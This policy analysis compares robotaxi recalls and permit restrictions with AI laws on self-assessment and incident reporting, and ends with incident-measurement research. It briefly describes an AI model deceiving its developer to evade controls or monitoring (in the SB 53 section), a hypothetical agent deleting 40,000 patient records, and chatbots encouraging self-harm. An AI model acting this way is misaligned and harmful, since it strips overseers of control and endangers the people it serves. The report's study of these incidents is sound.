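| April 11 and 19 | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricts freeway driving while it improves how its cars respond to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 12 | Waymo reports a recall of 3,871 vehicles before it has a remedy |
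| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs new software and starts returning cars to freeways |
| October 1 to November 6 | At least eight more incidents occur, and Waymo issues another update |
| A few days later | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| November 11 | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files two more recalls |

In the first version of its June filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo promised software improvements to keep its cars out of construction zones and to detect when they were in one, along with unspecified operational protocols. In an amended version, which NHTSA published in July, Waymo explained that the new software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its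 information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the incidents from October on, drawing on the November recall notice. Waymo issued an update on November 6 so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often, but three cars entered closed lanes within days. The DMV then called the company's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

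*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two November recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. When Waymo announced the recalls, it was still developing the remedy for closed lanes. It said the latest construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and described both recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety.

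Waymo's position has some merit. The law is supposed to make companies correct dangerous faults before anyone gets hurt, and Waymo filed these recalls without waiting for a serious crash. It also took its cars off the freeways in May before any regulator ordered it to. But the remedy it is now developing will be at least its third software change since June for the same kind of mistake. The June update may have made such mistakes rarer, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how often the cars encountered closed lanes before and after it.

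### Why driving is harder to repair than a part

A fault in driving behavior has less clear limits than a fault in a mechanical part. When a carmaker finds that a bracket cracks, it can identify the affected cars by production date, fit a stronger bracket, and test the new one until it breaks. The repair stays in place until someone removes it.

The same mistake can have several causes, which makes it harder to fix with a recall. On the morning of January 12, 2026, after the recall, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account and doesn't yet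 name a probable cause.

Waymo's November update could have worked as intended and still not prevented this incident. Preventing it might have required better training, a clearer video feed, or a rule that the car waits regardless of the remote worker's answer. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers.

Driving situations also vary far more than brackets do. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars missed signs at closed ramps, and in the Bay Area they drove between cones. According to the June filing, some cars did not recognize the construction zone, and some gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard. An engineer can replay all 13 incidents in a simulator until the new software handles each one, but the software may still fail when a work crew spaces the cones differently.

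Waymo's recall covers software versions going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before the incidents in April. The company began offering public rides on freeways only in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). More freeway driving probably exposed a problem that earlier testing had missed.

A later update can also bring a fault back or create a new one, which engineers call a regression. The school-bus problem was a regression, since it first appeared after Waymo changed its prediction software. Correcting a priority is especially likely to have side effects. For example, if Waymo makes its cars more reluctant to enter a lane marked with cones, it also has to test whether they stop in fast traffic when a crew has left a few cones beside an open lane.

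The most reliable remedy may be to keep the cars out of dangerous situations. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and drove on. That day the company restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a risk of flooding. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported the restriction as an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles. The restriction doesn't require the software to judge the depth of water, but it is only as reliable as Waymo's weather data and maps. NHTSA told the company to describe the permanent remedy in an amended report.

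### How to check whether a remedy works

To judge whether the school-bus fix worked, NHTSA needs to know how often Waymo's cars encountered stopped buses, how often they passed them illegally, and which software each car was running. The agency asked for all of this in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025). It also asked how Waymo learned of each incident, what role remote workers played, and what changes the company planned for the next 120 days. For incidents without a crash, it requested video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it.

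With those data, NHTSA could calculate a failure rate for each version. If the old software had failed once in every 500 encounters with school buses (an invented rate), the new software would have to handle about 1,500 encounters without a failure before NHTSA could be 95 percent confident that it was better. Showing with the same confidence that it failed less than once in 10,000 encounters would take about 30,000 without a failure. Researchers use the same calculation for deaths, but these numbers are manageable because a large fleet meets school buses every school day. Freeway closures are less common, so evidence about them takes longer to collect.

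Waymo could miss some failures, so NHTSA should also compare the company's list with an independent source. Stop-arm cameras are ideal for this.

Testing the updated cars directly would also help, and NHTSA has done this with Tesla's Autopilot. With Waymo's cars, it could park a school bus on a closed track and vary the lane, the lighting and the remote worker's answer. Waymo should not know all the variations in advance, and NHTSA would have to repeat the tests after later updates that affect how the cars respond to buses.

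Someone has to decide what result would count as a successful fix, preferably before seeing the data. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, which is a reasonable way to judge the size of the risk. But a company could match the human rate with software that still drives past hundreds of buses a year. NHTSA has not published a failure rate it would accept.

In a query about conventional cars, NHTSA can usually rely on owners to complain if a repair fails. Its file on *Recall 19V-293 Post Remedy Failures* (2025), for example, lists 63 separate reports. A robotaxi has no private owner, and an empty one has no passenger who might notice that it had broken the law. NHTSA therefore has to do more of the checking itself, and it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

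### Recalls and permit restrictions

The November events show what a state can do with a permit that NHTSA doesn't normally do with a recall.

| | Federal recall | California permit restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually starts it | The company | The DMV |
| Where it applies | Nationwide | California |
| What happens to the cars | They keep running unless the company limits them | They must stay off the roads concerned |
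| Who must be satisfied before normal service resumes | The company | The DMV |

The last row matters most. After the June recall, Waymo installed its update and decided for itself when to return to the freeways. If NHTSA thinks a remedy has failed, it has to investigate while the cars continue to drive. Under the California restriction, Waymo can't offer freeway rides in the state until it shows the DMV that its corrective action is effective, so it has a strong reason to collect the evidence quickly.

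*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the restriction covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. This seems a sensible way to gather evidence, since the specialist can brake if the software heads for a closed lane.

The DMV has no power outside California, but its decision affected other states. Waymo paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had allowed it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company could have kept using freeways in Arizona, Florida and Texas but chose not to.

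A restriction can also do harm. If Waymo's cars are safer on freeways than the human drivers who replace them, keeping them off will cause some crashes. The company's published safety comparisons leave out freeways, so they don't show whether its cars are safer there. The DMV had a stronger case for acting on construction zones than on freeway driving in general, because workers there are on foot, but it couldn't rely on the cars to stay out of those zones if they can't reliably recognize them.

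California's permit requirement doesn't cover Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, so recalls remain necessary even there. In states with no comparable permit, a recall may be the main formal response to a software fault.

### What police can do

California police long had no good way to deal with a driverless car that broke a traffic law. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, under a state law passed in 2024, officers can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours.

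The notice doesn't carry a fine, but the DMV can use it when deciding whether to restrict a permit. The risk of a restricted permit is probably more effective than a ticket. The Austin school district issued tickets of $300 each, so 19 would have cost Waymo only $5,700.

These notices also fill part of the gap in federal crash reporting. An officer can record that a car ran a red light even if it hit nothing, and the record doesn't depend on the company's choice of words. The main weakness is that an officer has to learn of the violation, so a month with few notices might mean the cars drove well or the police were busy elsewhere.

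### Do other companies learn from a recall?

A recall requires a company to fix only its own product. If Waymo recalls its software for mishandling school buses, Zoox and Tesla don't have to check whether theirs does the same. Sensible engineers at those companies will read Waymo's filing, but they have no obligation to act on it.

Aleksandar Bauranov's essay *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that this is why companies repeat one another's mistakes. Cruise recalled its cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 while trying to pull over. Eight months after that crash, a Waymo hit a metal barrier while turning, tried to pull over with the barrier hooked to it, and scraped five parked cars. Bauranov adds that NHTSA's database contains other cases of robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

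Bauranov doesn't say how many cases there were or how often the cars did stop. Moving after a collision is sometimes right, since a car left in a fast lane may cause another crash. But the two incidents suggest that every company should test whether its cars can detect a person or object caught underneath or attached to them before they move again.

Bauranov wants Congress to let NHTSA issue directives for automated vehicles modeled on those in aviation. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, Airbus replaced the speed probes on all its A330s and A340s, and regulators required airline pilots around the world to train for high-altitude stalls. Under Bauranov's proposal, once one company's cars had shown a dangerous behavior, NHTSA would set a deadline for every other company to test for the behavior, correct it if necessary and demonstrate the result. Each company would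 choose its own fix.

Bauranov is proposing a broader power than the aviation one he takes as his model. The Federal Aviation Administration's airworthiness directives normally apply to aircraft of the same design, so a directive about one maker's plane doesn't bind its competitors. Robotaxi companies write their own software, and a fault in one company's may not exist in another's. The broader power seems justified where the test is easy to run and the danger is serious, as with school buses, but it would be wasteful to make every company investigate every quirk of Waymo's software.

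A directive would also do little about the faults that make up most of the current record. Waymo provides more than 95 percent of American robotaxi rides, and most of the recent incidents involve its cars repeating mistakes that other Waymo cars had already made. Shared lessons would be more useful to companies just starting to carry passengers, which could avoid discovering the same problems on public roads.

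NHTSA has already tried a milder version. In July 2026, it sent developers across the industry a letter about interference with first responders and invited them to meetings, instead of asking one company for a recall. Four months later, Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet because cars had failed to stay stopped for police directing traffic. The letter may still have prompted useful work at Waymo or elsewhere, but it set no deadline for companies to prove that their cars could follow an officer's hand signals.

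## Which AI laws already rely on self-assessment and incident reports?

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all rely on AI companies to assess their own products and report serious incidents. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. The two state laws require companies to report far fewer incidents than NHTSA does. The EU act covers a wider range of harms, but companies usually have to report only serious ones.

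### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some count as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Cars are largely outside the Act because the EU regulates them through type approval.

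For most of the listed uses, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) may assess the system itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, much as an American carmaker attaches its certification label. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, biometric systems are currently the only listed use that can involve an outside assessor. For regulated products, the provider follows the product's usual procedure, which may also involve an outside assessor.

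The declaration covers how well the software does its job, whereas an American vehicle certificate doesn't cover how well the vehicle drives. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the technical standards that should make this measurable are late. Without them, a company selling software that screens job applicants has to decide for itself how many good candidates the software may wrongly reject.

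The Act deals with updates more directly than American vehicle law does. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must reassess it, while a robotaxi's certificate stays valid however often the driving software changes. The provider initially decides whether a change is substantial.

Providers also make the first judgment about whether the high-risk rules apply. NHTSA disputed a similar question with Zoox and Tesla. A provider may conclude that a system with a listed use isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. The provider must then document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request. The July amendment shortened the registration form and dropped the required summary of reasons, so the public will be able to see which exemption a provider relied on, but not why it thought the exemption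 applied.

That amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, also moved the start of the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for regulated products. The EU said it moved the dates because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that sells its first copy in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without assessing it. Software that changes every few months will probably not stay exempt for long.

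### Reporting serious incidents in Europe

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, the national agencies that police product safety (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act's definition of a serious incident, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

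The provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after learning of it, but only 10 days if someone died and two days if infrastructure was disrupted. If the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report usually goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

DLA Piper notes that industry has criticized many of the definition's terms as vague. Draft guidance from the Commission partly addresses this. According to Hunton, another law firm, the guidance lists misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behavior as examples of a malfunction. A malfunction has to be reported only if it causes one of the harms in the definition.

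The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Omnibus left the Act's general start date at August 2, 2026, when the reporting duty in Article 73 formally began to apply. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably covers almost nothing before then.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

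A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 turns these duties into specific steps. Companies that sign it agree to publish a summary of their safety framework where necessary, give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, and have independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused. The code sets the same limits of two, 10 and 15 days for incident reports and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. A report should describe the chain of events, the root cause and any related near misses, which NHTSA declined to collect for vehicles.

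Signing the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have announced any fines, and no incident report under this duty appears to be public.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, which the law calls large frontier developers, must also publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and limit catastrophic risks, and review it every year. They must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

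A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in a specific way, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Each large developer writes its own risk limits into its framework, because the law doesn't set any. The framework is still more useful than the voluntary self-assessments that NHTSA invites from vehicle companies, since the state can penalize a developer for a false or broken promise. But a developer can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less.

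Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or steals them without authorization, and a person is injured or killed.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

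The last category doesn't require any harm. In this respect SB 53 goes further than NHTSA's reporting order, which covers only crashes.

A company must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. By comparison, NHTSA's form has fields for the software version, the location and a full narrative.

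Officials may share the reports with other parts of government, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing anonymized annual summaries in 2027. As of early December 2026, no report or penalty under SB 53 appears to be public. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether companies had no incidents to report or had incidents and didn't report them.

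The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. SB 53 also protects certain employees, mainly those who assess or manage these risks, from retaliation for reporting serious dangers or violations. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The act now requires the same frameworks as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Summaries that give a threshold of 100 deaths describe the earlier text.

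New York's reporting rules differ mainly in their deadlines, which give developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

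MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final deal left out third-party audits and whistleblower protection, which earlier versions had included. Employees in New York will have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Losing both provisions seems a bad trade for a shorter reporting deadline, because a fast report can still omit important facts. Cruise filed its first report on the San Francisco crash within a day but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

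### How the AI rules compare with the vehicle rules

The table compares federal oversight of automated driving systems (ADS) with the AI laws as they will work once they fully apply.

| | US vehicles with an ADS | EU high-risk systems | EU models with systemic risk | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares safety | The manufacturer | Usually the provider, sometimes with an outside assessor | The provider, in its own risk assessment | The developer, in its own framework and risk assessments |
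| Against what standard | Federal standards for equipment, none for driving | The Act's general requirements, with technical standards still to come | The Act's general duties and, for signatories of the code, the provider's own risk limits | The developer's own framework |
| What triggers a report | Most crashes that cause damage or injury | Serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights | The same, plus serious security breaches under the code | Injury or death in certain cases, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception by a model |
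| Must companies report usage? | Not federally, though California collects mileage | No | No | No |
| Who can verify | NHTSA | National authorities or the AI Office | The AI Office, which can test the model | State officials, mainly by investigating suspected violations |
| Who can order a fix or a halt | NHTSA can order a recall, and a state can restrict a permit | National authorities or the AI Office | The Commission | Neither law creates a recall power |

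None of the AI laws requires companies to routinely report how much people use their systems, so regulators will have the same difficulty as NHTSA in calculating incident rates.

European officials have the strongest powers. For AI systems under its supervision, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and order access to the system. If the company doesn't cooperate, the office can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily revenue for each day of delay. A company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, could owe $5 million a day, compared with NHTSA's maximum of $27,874 a day for a late crash report.

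Even so, a power to inspect is useful only if officials know there is something to look for, and that often depends on whether the company had to report it.

### One incident under each law

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to clear duplicate files. The company that sells the agent also built the frontier model inside it and is large enough to meet every threshold in these laws. One Friday night the agent deletes 40,000 patient records. The company first learns of the deletion on Monday morning, when the hospital emails its support desk.

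The company's reporting duties depend on what happened over the weekend. The table lists those duties, assuming that all the laws fully apply and that the company has signed the European code.

| | Backups restore everything and nobody is hurt | The records are gone for good and the emergency department closes | The same, and a patient dies because doctors lacked the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, as a model with systemic risk | Probably no report | Probably to the AI Office by Wednesday | To the AI Office, probably by Wednesday |
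| EU, if the agent counts as high-risk | Probably no report | Probably to the AI Office by Wednesday | To the AI Office, probably by Wednesday |
| California | No report | No report | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, if this counts as losing control of the model |
| New York | No report | No report | To the new state office within 72 hours, on the same condition |

An agent that only tidies files probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the second row might not apply. It would be more likely to apply if the agent decided which emergency patients to treat first, which is one of the listed uses. The model duty applies either way. In Europe the hospital would also have to report the loss to the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the loss was unlikely to put patients at risk. That authority doesn't supervise the AI company's model, though.

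Under the California and New York laws, the company would not have to report permanently losing 40,000 patient records if nobody was hurt. A robotaxi company, however, has to tell NHTSA if one of its cars scrapes a parked car and causes $1,500 of damage. Legislators wrote the state laws to deal with catastrophes, and a narrow reporting requirement does keep officials from being overwhelmed by reports of software bugs. But several hospitals could lose records to the same fault before any one case had to be reported, whereas NHTSA's investigators can notice a pattern in minor crashes.

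If the agent misunderstood an instruction to delete duplicates, the company could argue that the agent had made an ordinary error and that nobody had lost control of the model. The incident would then fall outside the definition even though the patient had died.

When the deadline starts could be just as contentious. Suppose the support desk doesn't forward Monday's email to the safety team until Thursday. In Europe, if the company became aware on Monday, the two-day limit has already passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes New York's 72 hours as starting when the company determines that an incident occurred, which could give a company that investigates slowly more time to report. NHTSA's audit of Tesla's late crash reports raises a similar question.

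The hospital might also not report the incident, to protect its own reputation. From December 2027, European hospitals will have to tell the provider about serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents directly to officials, which gives officials a second source. But a hospital administrator may not know that they can report incidents this way, or whether the incident qualifies.

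### Proposals for outside testing

Most of the proposals made in late 2026 would give outsiders a larger role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, outlined federal legislation for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block dangerous training. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

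Embedded evaluators would address a weakness that the Cruise case exposed. An evaluator with access to Cruise's internal chat could have known about the dragging hours before the company briefed NHTSA. The benefit would depend on whether evaluators could tell the government without the company's permission, and on who could dismiss them for doing so.

Anthropic has begun hosting such evaluators voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves". One reason to doubt such voluntary measures is that NHTSA dropped its voluntary AV STEP program because it expected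 few companies to join.

Amodei's critics disagree about what is wrong with his approach. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the guidance of a company that is winning the race. Karpf was responding to an earlier essay. That essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), acknowledges that others accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules that suit its own business. The November outline partly answers Karpf because it would have Congress make the steps compulsory. But Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the outline met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

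Another dispute is over preemption, the replacement of state rules by federal ones. A bipartisan House draft from June would have blocked state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but in return it would create a legal duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes a power to block unsafe models.

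Anthropic's position drew criticism after a draft of its proposed federal legislation leaked. On December 7, Amodei conceded that the draft's preemption clause had been too broad and said federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

Congress has not passed any of these proposals, so no federal AI statute has displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thinks the White House may resist new rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the new Congress could produce a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

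## How far do the lessons carry over to general-purpose AI?

The lessons about measurement carry over well, but those about repairing faults carry over only partly. For both automated vehicles and AI models, a count of failures means little unless we know how much people use the system. Repairing faults is harder with AI models because many harms go unnoticed, nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and some failures could be too large to learn from afterwards.

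### What news reports miss

Most of what the public knows about AI failures comes from databases built on news stories. Automated vehicles are one of the few cases where such a database can be checked, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 75 vehicle incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help to compile. They compared its monthly counts with the California DMV's collision reports from January 2019 onward.

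The two records hardly moved together. The news database had at most four incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall in step and 0 means no such relationship. Allowing two months for news coverage to catch up raised it only to 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the number of incidents and the recent trend. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. A statistic called kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

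(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, so 0.062 is close to none. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the news database had no incidents in 46 months, while the DMV had at least one collision every month. The exact percentages are doubtful because the paper counts 85 shared months, although its dates span only 74.

News coverage can be a misleading measure of how often incidents happen. After Cruise stopped driving in October 2023, its collisions in the DMV's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the news database rose slightly because journalists were writing about the company.

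Abraham and colleagues then compared the number of incidents with the miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the news database recorded 39 incidents, and companies drove 23.4 million automated test miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile fell, so they concluded that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explained the number of incidents. This is plausible, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

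The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is rough. The miles were all in California, but some incidents happened elsewhere. The news database includes near misses and software anomalies, as well as incidents involving Teslas under human supervision, which the DMV's rules don't cover. The DMV's records include minor bumps that no journalist would report. The low correlation shows that newsworthy incidents are a poor guide to how often collisions happen, but given these differences, it doesn't prove that the news database is inaccurate. Newsworthy incidents may be a poor guide to severity too. The database's severity ratings, which concern national security, put the fatal Uber crash in Tempe below allegations about how Tesla described its software.

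The researchers recommend that experts use their knowledge of the industry to interpret the incidents. They tried this themselves and, using only news reports, identified Waymo's arrival in California and Cruise's expansion and exit. But they already knew that history. Experts judging chatbots would have no mandatory record to check their conclusions against.

### What could replace miles?

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. Miles driven are a reasonable measure of exposure for cars, but there are several possible measures for a language model, and each leaves something out.

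| Measure | Where it helps | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Mistakes in short answers | One query may ask for a recipe, and another may start hours of unsupervised work |
| Users | Harm that builds up over time, such as dependence on a chatbot | Some people send thousands of messages and others send two |
| Agent hours | Programs that work on their own | An agent that makes the same mistakes in half the time looks twice as dangerous |
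| Tasks by risk class | Comparing versions on similar work | The company decides which tasks are risky, and may not foresee some of them |

The choice can reverse the result. Suppose a company sells an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files (all the figures are invented).

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1 million | 10 million |
| Tasks in which the agent could delete files | 100,000 | 200,000 |
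| Harmful deletions | 100 | 300 |
| Deletions per million tasks | 100 | 30 |
| Deletions per 1,000 tasks in which they were possible | 1 | 1.5 |

The agent's rate of wrong deletions per task fell by 70 percent, but only because the company had added millions of tasks in which deletion was impossible. On tasks where the agent could delete files, it became 50 percent more likely to delete the wrong ones. Robotaxi companies can similarly lower their crash rates by driving more miles on easy roads.

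Spending is an even weaker measure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which makes a case for AI insurance, divides the number of public AI incidents by what businesses spend on access to AI models. The ratio fell to 8.7 percent of its starting value, because incidents roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold. But many public incidents involve private individuals making deepfakes, and business spending doesn't measure how often they do that.

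Mengesha and colleagues made a more careful estimate. They estimated in how many conversations Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
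| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Chatbots apparently became safer per conversation but harmed more people in total. The raw figures from the AI Incident Database would have made the change look far more dramatic. They rose from two cases to between 10,014 and 110,025, mostly because two entries each described a large group of users or chatbots.

These estimates are uncertain. The researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot, and the figures on harmful responses came from especially challenging conversations, so the real totals may be much lower. They estimated only a 59 percent probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. OpenAI and its competitors could replace much of this guesswork by publishing standard counts. Lin and colleagues warn that companies have to plan for this before deployment, since they may not be able to reconstruct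 usage data they never collected.

### Harms that nobody notices

A crash leaves a damaged car and often a witness, but someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was wrong, and a doctor who treats them later may not ask where the advice came from. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that the companies running AI agents may not see the consequences of the agents' actions. Automated monitoring also misses many simpler failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

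Incident counts are less reliable for AI than for robotaxis because more of the harm is hidden. The lesson that regulators need a second source of data therefore applies even more strongly to AI. For chatbots, that data might come from hospitals, schools and user surveys.

Regulators would also have an advantage that they lack with cars, because harmful responses can be common enough to measure by sampling. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations about self-harm and found a harmful response in 800, they could put the rate at 8 percent, give or take about half a percentage point, without waiting for anyone to complain. But sampling raises a privacy problem, since these are conversations that people would least want a stranger to read. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes work out who the users were.

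### Models that nobody can recall

Waymo can update or stop every car it runs. A company that hosts its own AI model can do the same, perhaps faster, by replacing the version all its customers use. The lessons of vehicle recalls apply fully to such models, including the lesson that a quick update may not fix the fault.

The lessons apply much less to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Abraham and colleagues contrast the Tempe crash, after which Uber stopped testing within days, with deepfake software that people had copied thousands of times. No authority could recall those copies from anonymous users. The researchers estimate that, after allowing for media attention and the availability of tools, deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months of their data.

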